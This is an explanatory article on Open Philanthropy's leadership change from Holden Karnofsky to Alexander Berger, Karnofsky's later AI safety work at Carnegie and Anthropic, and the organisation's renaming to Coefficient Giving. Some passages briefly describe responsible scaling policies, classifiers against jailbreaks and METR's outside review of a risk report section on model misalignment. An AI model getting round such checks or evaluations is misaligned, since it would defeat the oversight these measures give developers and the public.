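# Open Philanthropy's Leadership from Holden Karnofsky to Alexander Berger

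## The funder and its division between two chief executives

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that researches causes, advises wealthy donors and recommends grants. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It works on problems including malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and since 2015 it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Holden Karnofsky ran it at first. From 2021 he shared the job with Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023 when Karnofsky began working on AI risk full-time. The handover matters for AI safety because the two had divided the organisation between them, with Karnofsky responsible for all the AI grants.

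### From GiveWell Labs to an independent funder

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. By 2011 Karnofsky thought GiveWell's method had become too narrow. GiveWell declared in advance which fields it would search. It also could not tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so it favoured charities that could absorb almost any sum. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) described a new arm that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. The arm would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had promised at least $1 million before anyone had picked a project. Berger, then a new analyst at GiveWell, helped found the new arm.

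GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, with Karnofsky as executive director. By then most staff worked only on GiveWell or only on Open Philanthropy. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) also wrote that the GiveWell name confused people about what Open Philanthropy was looking for, and that he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation. The first board consisted of Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Berger and Karnofsky.

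The new organisation was a limited liability company that employed the staff but did not make grants directly. It sent recommendations to Good Ventures or another charitable vehicle, which paid the grants. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy (Stanford PACS), Tuna explained that she and Moskovitz had wanted to build research that other donors could also use.

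A chief executive of Open Philanthropy can therefore recommend grants, but the organisation does "not ultimately control" what the couple do with their own money, as Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. How much this limits the chief executive has varied with how closely the couple oversee grants. In the very early days, the approval process for a grant was an email to Tuna. Later the staff settled many decisions themselves, until the couple became more involved again around 2023. The 2021 division between two chief executives seems to belong to the period of looser oversight, when a chief executive's recommendation was closer to a final decision.

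### Karnofsky and Berger before 2021

Karnofsky supplied many of the ideas the organisation used to choose its grants. One was hits-based giving, or backing many projects that will probably fail because a few enormous successes can make up for the rest. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and another with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because each prevents 500 deaths on average.

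Another was worldview diversification, which meant putting substantial money behind every worldview that the organisation finds highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Karnofsky's argument for it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money in one field does only twice the good, and one worldview out of ten is five times as good as each of the others, spending the whole budget on the best one yields 10 units of good. An even split yields 14, five from the best and one from each of the other nine. Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, which is roughly what some advocates of work on the far future believe.

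Karnofsky first came across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and doubted it for years, mostly because he could find few people with relevant expertise who were worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons not to worry but weren't bothering to explain them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he dropped this guess as he got to know machine learning researchers, and concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Over the same years he became less insistent on feedback loops, the cycle of trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. He called his change of mind a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund AI work.

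Berger gave him the same credit in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). Karnofsky had given much the same account eight years earlier, and Tuna's recollection fits, so the credit probably reflects more than the usual generosity of a farewell note. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI gradually, partly by trusting the colleagues closest to it.

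Berger studied philosophy and education policy at Stanford, lived for a time in India, and found GiveWell in 2010 by typing "best charity" into Google. He volunteered there for part of a summer, adding footnotes to its website, and joined in July 2011 as its fifth employee, according to the EA Forum's *Alexander Berger*. He later led Open Philanthropy's first search for causes, especially in US policy, and hired and trained the people who ran them. His official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Alexander Berger*, lists him as the first employee of the independent organisation in 2017. He then took charge of work on scientific research, farm animal welfare and land use.

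He also openly doubted longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. He explained why in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a July 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder is Open Philanthropy. He thought that longtermist recommendations tended to be either bland or hard to defend as robustly good, and that his longtermist colleagues were well short of spending their budget because they did not know what to fund. He preferred to bet on tactics that had worked before. He did not dismiss AI safety altogether, and when the interviewer brought up practical research on existing machine learning systems, where researchers can see whether a fix works, he called it "awesome".

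### The arrangement of June 2021

In June 2021 Berger became co-chief executive at Karnofsky's invitation. Both men now reported directly to the board. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky listed what each would oversee.

| | Karnofsky: longtermist | Berger: Global Health and Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Grant programmes | Potential risks from advanced AI; biosecurity and pandemic preparedness; efforts to increase the number of people working to safeguard the long-run future | Global health and development, including charities that GiveWell recommends; scientific research; farm animal welfare; criminal justice reform; other causes |
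| Research | Choice of causes and "worldview investigations" for AI and biosecurity | A team of research fellows looking for new causes in health and wellbeing |

The titles changed more than the work did, since Karnofsky had long overseen the longtermist grants and Berger had run much of the rest. Berger told 80,000 Hours that the change felt "a lot more continuous" from the inside than the interviewer's picture of an organisation splitting in two. His side was already overseeing about $175 million in grants a year, according to Good Ventures' *Alexander Berger on Improving Global Health and Wellbeing*.

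Karnofsky gave three differences between the divisions. First, Berger's staff put more weight on evidence, precedent and track record, while longtermist staff often worked on problems with little of any of these. Second, Berger's grants were more likely to produce recognisable results within about ten years. Longtermist staff could track intermediate steps, but some key premises might stay unclear for decades. Third, staff judged longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, and Global Health and Wellbeing grants by how much they increased health (measured, for instance, in years of life) or wellbeing across the world.

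Until then colleagues had called Berger's side "near-termist", and before that "short-termist", simply because the other side was longtermist. Karnofsky dropped the word because it wrongly suggested that the work placed no value on future generations. Berger also objected that "neartermism" sounded like a philosophical claim that helping people sooner is better in itself, a view he did not hold and thought almost nobody defended. The staff surveyed people inside and outside the organisation before choosing "Global Health and Wellbeing". "Evident impact", which came about third, would have better described how the division worked, but Berger wanted a name for what the work was trying to achieve.

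### Programmes that fit awkwardly

Farm animal welfare is the oddest fit in Global Health and Wellbeing. Oehlsen (2024) explains in a footnote to *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that the division includes farm animals in practice. But a measure of "health and wellbeing" doesn't settle how much a hen's life counts relative to a human's. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated that campaigns to make companies give up caged eggs spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, while a year of human life costs about $100 through malaria nets. Per dollar, the campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen-year is worth as much as a human year, 100 times as much if it is worth a hundredth, and none if chickens have no moral significance.

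The organisation had been treating animals as a separate matter. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described three worldviews: longtermist, near-termist with animals included, and near-termist centred on humans. The June arrangement put both near-termist worldviews under one chief executive. If the division is based on feedback, though, animal welfare belongs with Berger. Funders could see the cage-free campaigns winning, and Berger thought funding for them had grown more than tenfold as a result.

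Policy advocacy also makes the division between the two sides less clear. Karnofsky acknowledged in the announcement that Berger's side funded a good deal of low-probability, high-upside work, including advocacy and scientific research. In criminal justice reform, the staff did not run a calculation for every grant. They backed a program officer and watched the size of the US prison population. Berger said five years of growth would have raised doubts, even though nobody could observe what would have happened without the grants. This feedback is much weaker than what a trial of bed nets provides. Berger described the gap between the two outlooks as largely a matter of degree.

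Biosecurity was part of Karnofsky's longtermist division, but in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, people had reason to want faster vaccines regardless of their views about the far future. In 2023 the organisation renamed the division Global Catastrophic Risks because, as Berger explained, it did not regard risks from AI and pandemics as only long-term issues.

### One grant under both measures

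A hypothetical $100 million biosecurity grant to speed up the development of vaccines and antivirals against new pathogens is also a good test of how much the measures differed.

Berger's division measured good in units equal to the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumed that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of that income, and it converted gains in health into the same unit. The cost-effectiveness bar is the minimum good per dollar that a grant must be expected to do. In 2024 Berger put it at 2,000 units per dollar, or about one extra year of healthy life for every $50.

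Cotra estimated the cost-effectiveness of this kind of work on the longtermist measure. If funding brings a mature rapid-response technology forward from, say, 2041 to 2040, the world avoids some fraction of one year's risk of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic. She told 80,000 Hours that this came to roughly $200 trillion per world saved, so a $100 million grant would buy a 1 in 2 million chance of saving the world. Cotra considered the price quite good, since $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's economic output.

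That chance can be valued with the health measure. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 2 million chance of saving all of them is worth 4,000 lives on average. If each person has 40 healthy years left, the grant buys 160,000 healthy years at $625 each, more than twelve times the price Berger's division would accept. A malaria grant of the same size that just met the bar would buy the full 2 million years but have no obvious effect on the odds of a catastrophe.

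The conversion is crude and overstates the gap. It leaves out the people, possibly a very large number, whom faster vaccines would save in ordinary epidemics, and it uses a $50 bar from after 2022, when the organisation roughly doubled its standard. Cotra offered the $200 trillion figure as a conservative floor, not as typical of longtermist grants, and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Most of the disagreement comes from counting people who do not exist yet, which makes a 1 in 2 million chance look worth funding.

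### AI under the arrangement

Karnofsky alone oversaw the AI grants. He also oversaw the research into how much weight AI deserved, including Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform the world economy. Her median date was 2055. Cotra had taken on the question because the answer could affect how the budget was spent.

Some evidence suggests that Berger left Karnofsky's grants to Karnofsky. While Berger was co-chief executive, the organisation agreed to fund the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, as part of its support for people working on catastrophic risks. Berger later wrote that he did not think the grant was a major risk to the institution, so he felt it "wasn't my place to try to stop it". The building became a symbol of hypocrisy for critics of effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and by 2024 Berger regarded his silence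 as a mistake. The case suggests that each co-chief executive would intervene in the other's grants only when he saw a danger to the whole organisation, but it is a single case, which Berger recounted after the purchase had become an embarrassment, and it concerned a building rather than an AI grant.

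## Karnofsky's move from running the funder to working on AI safety

In practice, Karnofsky and Berger divided the chief executive's job for about twenty months. On 23 February 2023 Karnofsky announced that he would go on leave from 8 March to try working directly on AI safety, and that Berger would run Open Philanthropy alone in the meantime. Karnofsky gave up the chief executive's job that year but remained an employee until 29 April 2024, though people often say he left in 2023.

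### From leave to Anthropic

Karnofsky expected to be away for around three months, possibly longer. Staff had known since 20 January, and Berger had already run the organisation alone once, during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021. Karnofsky did not return to the job. On 27 July, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would work only on AI and that his title would change from co-chief executive to Director of AI Strategy. In February he had said that he would join or start another organisation if he worked on AI full-time. He explained in a footnote to the July announcement that he did not yet want to do so, and that Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety for now.

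Nine months later, in April 2024, Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that confusion about this was a serious problem because he had overseen grantmaking for so long. He also wanted to get away from the power that funders have over the people around them. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least at first.

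In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Fortune reported it on 13 February in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic told Fortune that he was a "member of the technical staff" who worked on safety planning and reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

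### Why he gave up running a funder

In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within a decade. He put the chance below 50% but still found it uncomfortably high, and thought he might be more useful working on the problem himself than funding others to do so. He had also always wanted to help build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely. He had handed GiveWell to Hassenfeld and hoped to do the same again.

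Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without Karnofsky. They saw Berger's promotion in 2021, which put him in charge of more than half of the staff and the giving, as a large step towards that, and they had been preparing for Karnofsky's leave for over a year. The planning began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the handover was not simply a reaction to the AI boom, though the boom may have affected the timing. Karnofsky told a reader that the move was partly about when he expected powerful AI, but also about the opportunities he saw and Open Philanthropy's stage of development.

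Some readers of the announcement were puzzled, including one who had expected Karnofsky to do much more for AI safety by running a large funder than through direct work. The worry is reasonable, since the head of an organisation that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year can pay for many people like himself. But another reader pointed out that Karnofsky had spent much of the previous year or two writing a blog, so he was probably giving up less grantmaking than his title implied. He also planned to coordinate companies and researchers, which is closer to running an organisation than to writing code.

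### Safety standards and if-then commitments

The first project he wanted to try was AI safety standards. Such a standard states which dangerous abilities a company must test its AI for and what it must do if it finds them. A company might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If so, the company must be able to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model, and it must wait until it can. Karnofsky expected companies to adopt such rules voluntarily at first and hoped that governments might later require them. The Alignment Research Center was already working on the idea, and its evaluation team later became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

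Karnofsky and METR developed the idea into what they called responsible scaling policies and pitched it to AI companies. Anthropic adopted the first version of its own policy in September 2023, less than two months after Karnofsky's change of title. He favoured the policies because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree to pause under certain conditions. But he wrote that autumn that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

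At Carnegie he continued the same work, but wanted to reach people who knew international affairs and were outside the circles already worried about AI. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he wrote there about the principles behind voluntary commitments, which he called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays the model if necessary. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored such rules was close to building more capable models.

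Karnofsky says he began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. That would be around autumn 2024, while he was still at Carnegie, so the job he took in January continued work he was already doing for the company.

### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who used to work at OpenAI. Her brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. In 2023 he wrote that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity.

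Karnofsky himself also sat on OpenAI's board, from 2017 to 2021. One critic, replying to the announcement of his leave, noted that he had joined the board as part of a deal in which Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The critic added that in 2017, under Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. The critic also argued that self-regulation can easily become an effort to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a person with a stake in the companies might not notice his own bias.

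Karnofsky answered that he often opened meetings by disclosing the conflict. He said it might limit him to advising on standards without formal powers, and he might even decide that he could not work on them at all. He also expected many opinions on standards to come from AI company employees, who had a more direct conflict than his, and he did not think anyone could exclude them. Two years later he worked for an AI company, where his main job was the policy.

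Karnofsky told critics of the OpenAI grant that the money was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and that he did not think it had been crucial at any point. He accepted that building such powerful AI poses big risks to the world, and he thought OpenAI's products had already added to them through hype and acceleration. He could not discuss everything he knew because, as a former board member, he owed the company confidentiality.

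One reason Karnofsky gave for moving to Carnegie was that he would no longer appear to have a say in grants while married to the president of an AI company. Berger did not mention this conflict when he announced the departure. But Adam Scholl, commenting on Karnofsky's own announcement, found it more alarming for someone with this conflict to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky would try to convert the equity into cash.

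Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell or donate all of her equity. The decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and he could not claim to be impartial about her company even if she owned no shares. He would have no authority at Carnegie over grants or any significant resources except his own time. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of her equity, if it had any effect.

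In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky declined to give the size of the stake because he thought readers already had enough context. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that $1 billion and tens of billions buy very different amounts of power, even for someone who plans to give the money away. This objection has become stronger since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). At that price, one per cent of the company is worth $15 billion.

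The argument about voting rights has probably weakened. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes a special share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and has no economic value, so much of the founders' control no longer comes from shares they could sell.

### His case for working inside an AI company

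In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky explained his choice to join Anthropic. Part of his reason was personal, as he thought the main thing a nonprofit can offer is neutrality and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. He did not think everyone who cared about AI safety should join Anthropic.

He argued more generally that a company with some of the best models can reduce risk in ways outsiders can't. It can develop protections cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract staff by being responsible, which pushes other companies to compete on safety. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave, because it has them and can see how people use them.

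He compared this to the cage-free campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded, which he considered the organisation's most successful programme. Advocates had more success asking companies for changes they could afford than asking governments to ban factory farming. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a lot of hens benefit even if only half of the companies keep their promises about eggs, while a single dangerous model from an AI company without good protections might still cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky answers that partial adoption still helps, because the AI systems of several responsible companies could detect and counter a rogue one. He also agreed that reducing the risk to a low level would require government policy.

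Critics object that Anthropic makes the race faster by competing in it. Karnofsky thinks they wrongly picture a group of companies that would all like to slow down if only the others would. In his view, too many of them do not believe in the risks or do not care, and they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome that slowdown but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh it. His conclusion depends on this comparison, but he offers no estimate of either side. Someone could accept most of his picture and still reach the opposite conclusion if they thought that Anthropic speeds up its rivals a great deal or that they rarely copy its protections.

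### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from its AI. Early versions set out the protections that each level of AI capability would require. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. It pushed researchers to build programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and many departments to cooperate on using them. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he doubted that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the policy.

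People understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by severely restricting who could use the models. He began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, a month after he joined.

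Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, names Karnofsky as the leader of the policy's development. The new version separates what the whole industry would have to do to keep risks low from what Anthropic itself plans to do. Anthropic sets out its plans in a roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals and publishes regular reports on how risky its models are. The policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause on its own if it can't make a model safe. According to GovAI, the company's reasons include that less careful rivals would take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone, and that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level.

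Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them, as Mowshowitz noted, but he had helped invent this kind of policy. Other critics said that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding and that people had made career decisions because of it.

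Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that METR's first description of such policies in 2023 already contained an escape clause. He defended his own consistency better than the company's. One of the sharpest critics accepted that Karnofsky had been clear all along and objected instead to what other employees had said. Karnofsky wished the original policy had looked less like a promise to act alone.

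The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with his claim in 2024 that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity. By his own account, the old rules could have stopped Anthropic's progress for years, and removing them presumably made the company more valuable. His reasons may still be right. But he also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be a good idea in some circumstances, and in February 2026 he was keeping his list of those circumstances private. That made it harder for outsiders to judge how much the conflict of interest affected him.

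Outside review is supposed to supply some of the missing scrutiny. The new policy requires it only at a very high level of capability, because Karnofsky considered it too experimental to promise sooner, but Anthropic began arranging reviews straight away. By July the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is METR's assessment of part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expected to work under different terms in future.

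## Berger as sole chief executive and the change of name

Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023. He had run the Global Health and Wellbeing division and Karnofsky had run Global Catastrophic Risks, so both needed new heads. Berger filled the Global Health and Wellbeing post immediately, but the AI work did not get a permanent overseer until March 2025.

### Who led the two divisions

Emily Oehlsen, who had joined Open Philanthropy as a research fellow in April 2021, took over Global Health and Wellbeing. Berger wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that she had effectively been running the division since about the time Karnofsky went on leave. Karnofsky's July 2023 announcement named nobody to replace him in the other division. Berger was by then running the whole organisation, so the leaders of the AI teams presumably reported to him for the rest of the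 year.

In early 2024 Howie Lempel became interim managing director for Global Catastrophic Risks. He had led the organisation's first work on such risks in 2014 and later ran 80,000 Hours. He and Berger wanted to try the arrangement before making it permanent, but it did not last. Oehlsen took on biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025, by which time Berger had promoted her to President. Berger (2025) announced these changes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* but did not say when Lempel gave up the job or who oversaw AI between Lempel and Oehlsen, though it may have been Berger himself.

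| Period | Health and wellbeing | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to early 2024 | Oehlsen | Presumably Berger | Claire Zabel, by early 2024 |
| Early to mid-2024 | Oehlsen | Lempel (interim) | Zabel, under Lempel |
| Mid-2024 to March 2025 | Oehlsen, then Otis Reid | Unclear | Oehlsen |
| From March 2025 | Reid | Oehlsen | Oehlsen |

Berger had few senior people to choose from on the catastrophic-risk side, which he blamed on slow hiring. He wrote in March 2024 that the division's grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its programme staff had only doubled. He nearly missed Lempel, but a colleague mentioned that Lempel was thinking about his next job. Much of the shortage dates from before Karnofsky stepped down, so the handover mainly exposed an existing problem.

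The team that funds technical AI safety also changed leaders in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed its grants, decided to concentrate on tracking what AI can do. Peter Favaloro took over late that year, after the organisation failed to find a senior outsider with the right experience. For part of 2024 several interim leaders served at once, and by March 2025 only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the leadership team of a year earlier. Any disruption to the AI grants from the handover would most likely have occurred in 2024.

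According to Coefficient Giving, Caleb Watney became its first managing director of public policy in 2026. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy. His post combines work from both sides of the old division between health and catastrophic risks. He oversees US AI policy, which was on Karnofsky's side in 2021, and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports subjects that were on Berger's side, including housing reform, economic growth and scientific progress. He also oversees government relations.

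Other AI work stayed where it was. Oehlsen's official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, describes her as leading AI and biosecurity, so Watney may report to her on AI. Her deputy oversees technical AI safety and capacity building, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*.

Having one person deal with Washington on all of this probably helps. But Watney's job is also to promote faster technological progress generally while supporting restraints on one technology. Open Philanthropy had required its innovation programme not to unduly increase risks from emerging technology, and Watney is now responsible for both promoting innovation and meeting that condition.

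### The withdrawals of 2024

In his March 2024 letter, Berger warned that Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved again and would now have input on some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. He thought the couple still deferred to staff about as much as they should. Tuna similarly told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz manage uncertainty largely by investing in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgement.

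On 14 June 2024, Berger (2024) reported in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. According to Good Ventures, the sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole programme closed. Open Philanthropy had given more than $750 million in 2023, so 5% would be roughly $38 million a year. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

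The statement did not list the sub-causes. Berger gave one example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but the couple would not fund: research into whether digital minds could matter morally. Rethink Priorities, a research group, later wrote that Good Ventures had also stopped funding work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and that this funding had paid for much of the group's research. The total farm animal welfare budget stayed the same.

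Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too fast. Each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt more committed to. Some readers suspected this was a polite way of saying the couple found certain topics embarrassing. Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He wrote that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and that he did not want to use them defending grants he only half believed in. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time, and nobody had yet convinced him to fund it ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He declined to go through the decisions one by one because he expected people to use the details against him.

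One critic, whose organisation had lost grants, argued that the unusual topics had attracted many of the best thinkers and several other wealthy donors, so dropping them would lose far more than 5%. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building alternative grantmaking programmes, which made the field more dependent on one couple. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of the responsibility for this and said he regretted it.

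Another reader suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, so that nobody could blame the couple for its choices. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. He said, for example, that people in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because a group he had funded for unrelated work later supported the candidate.

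Moskovitz said that he had no structural control over Open Philanthropy and that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors. He said he would be happy to leave the board or to dilute his vote by enlarging it. His account seems broadly right, since a board without him could recommend shrimp grants but would still need a donor to fund them.

In October 2025 the couple partly eased their limits. Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The earlier limits had evidently covered AI policy too. It is hard to attribute the limits or their easing to the change of chief executive, since the couple made the decisions. It is unclear whether Karnofsky could have talked them out of the limits.

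### A new name and more donors

Berger concluded from the withdrawals that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. He said the withdrawals had brought forward his plans to work with other philanthropists. Serving other donors had been part of the idea from the start, and in March 2024 Berger already intended to try a fund with several of them. Good Ventures was also approaching the rate of spending that the couple wanted, which left the staff freer to help other people give.

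The first such fund was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024 to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries. A donor who had worked with Open Philanthropy before suggested pooling money, and twelve funders eventually committed more than $125 million. Until then philanthropists had spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem. A pooled fund takes more work at the start, because staff have to set out a strategy and recruit donors who agree with it. After that, programme officers can decide quickly, and a charity can apply to one place instead of several.

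On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into multidonor funds. AI safety grants now come under the Navigating Transformative AI fund. Donors who prefer to choose their own grants can ask for a tailored list, and those new to a field can take a series of learning sessions. Staff also help donors with legal vehicles and checks on grantees. Coefficient Giving (2025) invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Eight months earlier, it had typically advised people planning to give $1 million or more.

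The announcement presented the new name as a sign of this work with other funders. A coefficient multiplies the quantity beside it, and the organisation hopes to multiply its donors' impact. Berger gave the same reason in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, as did Upstatement, the agency that designed the new website, in *Coefficient Giving*.

None of these three accounts gives distance from effective altruism or confusion with OpenAI as a reason for the new name, though either could have played a part. In March 2024 Berger wrote that he wanted a little more independence from the effective altruism community and its brand, while remaining its largest funder. But the old name did not mention effective altruism, so dropping it was an odd way to seek that independence. In September 2026 Berger said that the effective altruism label carried a lot of baggage, but that he still believed in the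 goal behind it and Coefficient Giving still funded much of the movement's infrastructure.

Money from other donors came to more than $100 million in 2024, about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed. In 2025 it passed $200 million out of a total of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so other donors supplied about a fifth. The team that works with them grew from two people to ten that year.

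Good Ventures remained by far the largest funder. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy had said that Tuna and Moskovitz also covered its operating costs. The mission stayed the same, and staff still chose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects, how little attention others give it and how much philanthropy can do about it. They also kept the two ways of judging grants that had separated the divisions in 2021.

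Having more donors makes it harder to tell what the organisation as a whole has decided. If an outside donor gives $10 million for work on lead, and Good Ventures responds by moving $10 million of its own from lead to AI, the outside donor has in effect paid for AI grants. In March 2025 Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for handling such cases, beyond being open with donors about the risk. The public grants database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, so it was becoming a worse guide to total grantmaking.

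### Independence and AI wealth

The next large group of donors is likely to come from the AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger calculated that spending a tenth of that each year would amount to four or five Gates Foundations. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include Karnofsky's wife, say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

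In that interview, from September 2026, Smith told Berger that some people saw Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said Coefficient Giving had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of his colleagues.

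He is literally right. Anthropic has since created its own fund, which its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes as a wholly owned company. If stockholders approve, the fund will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion.

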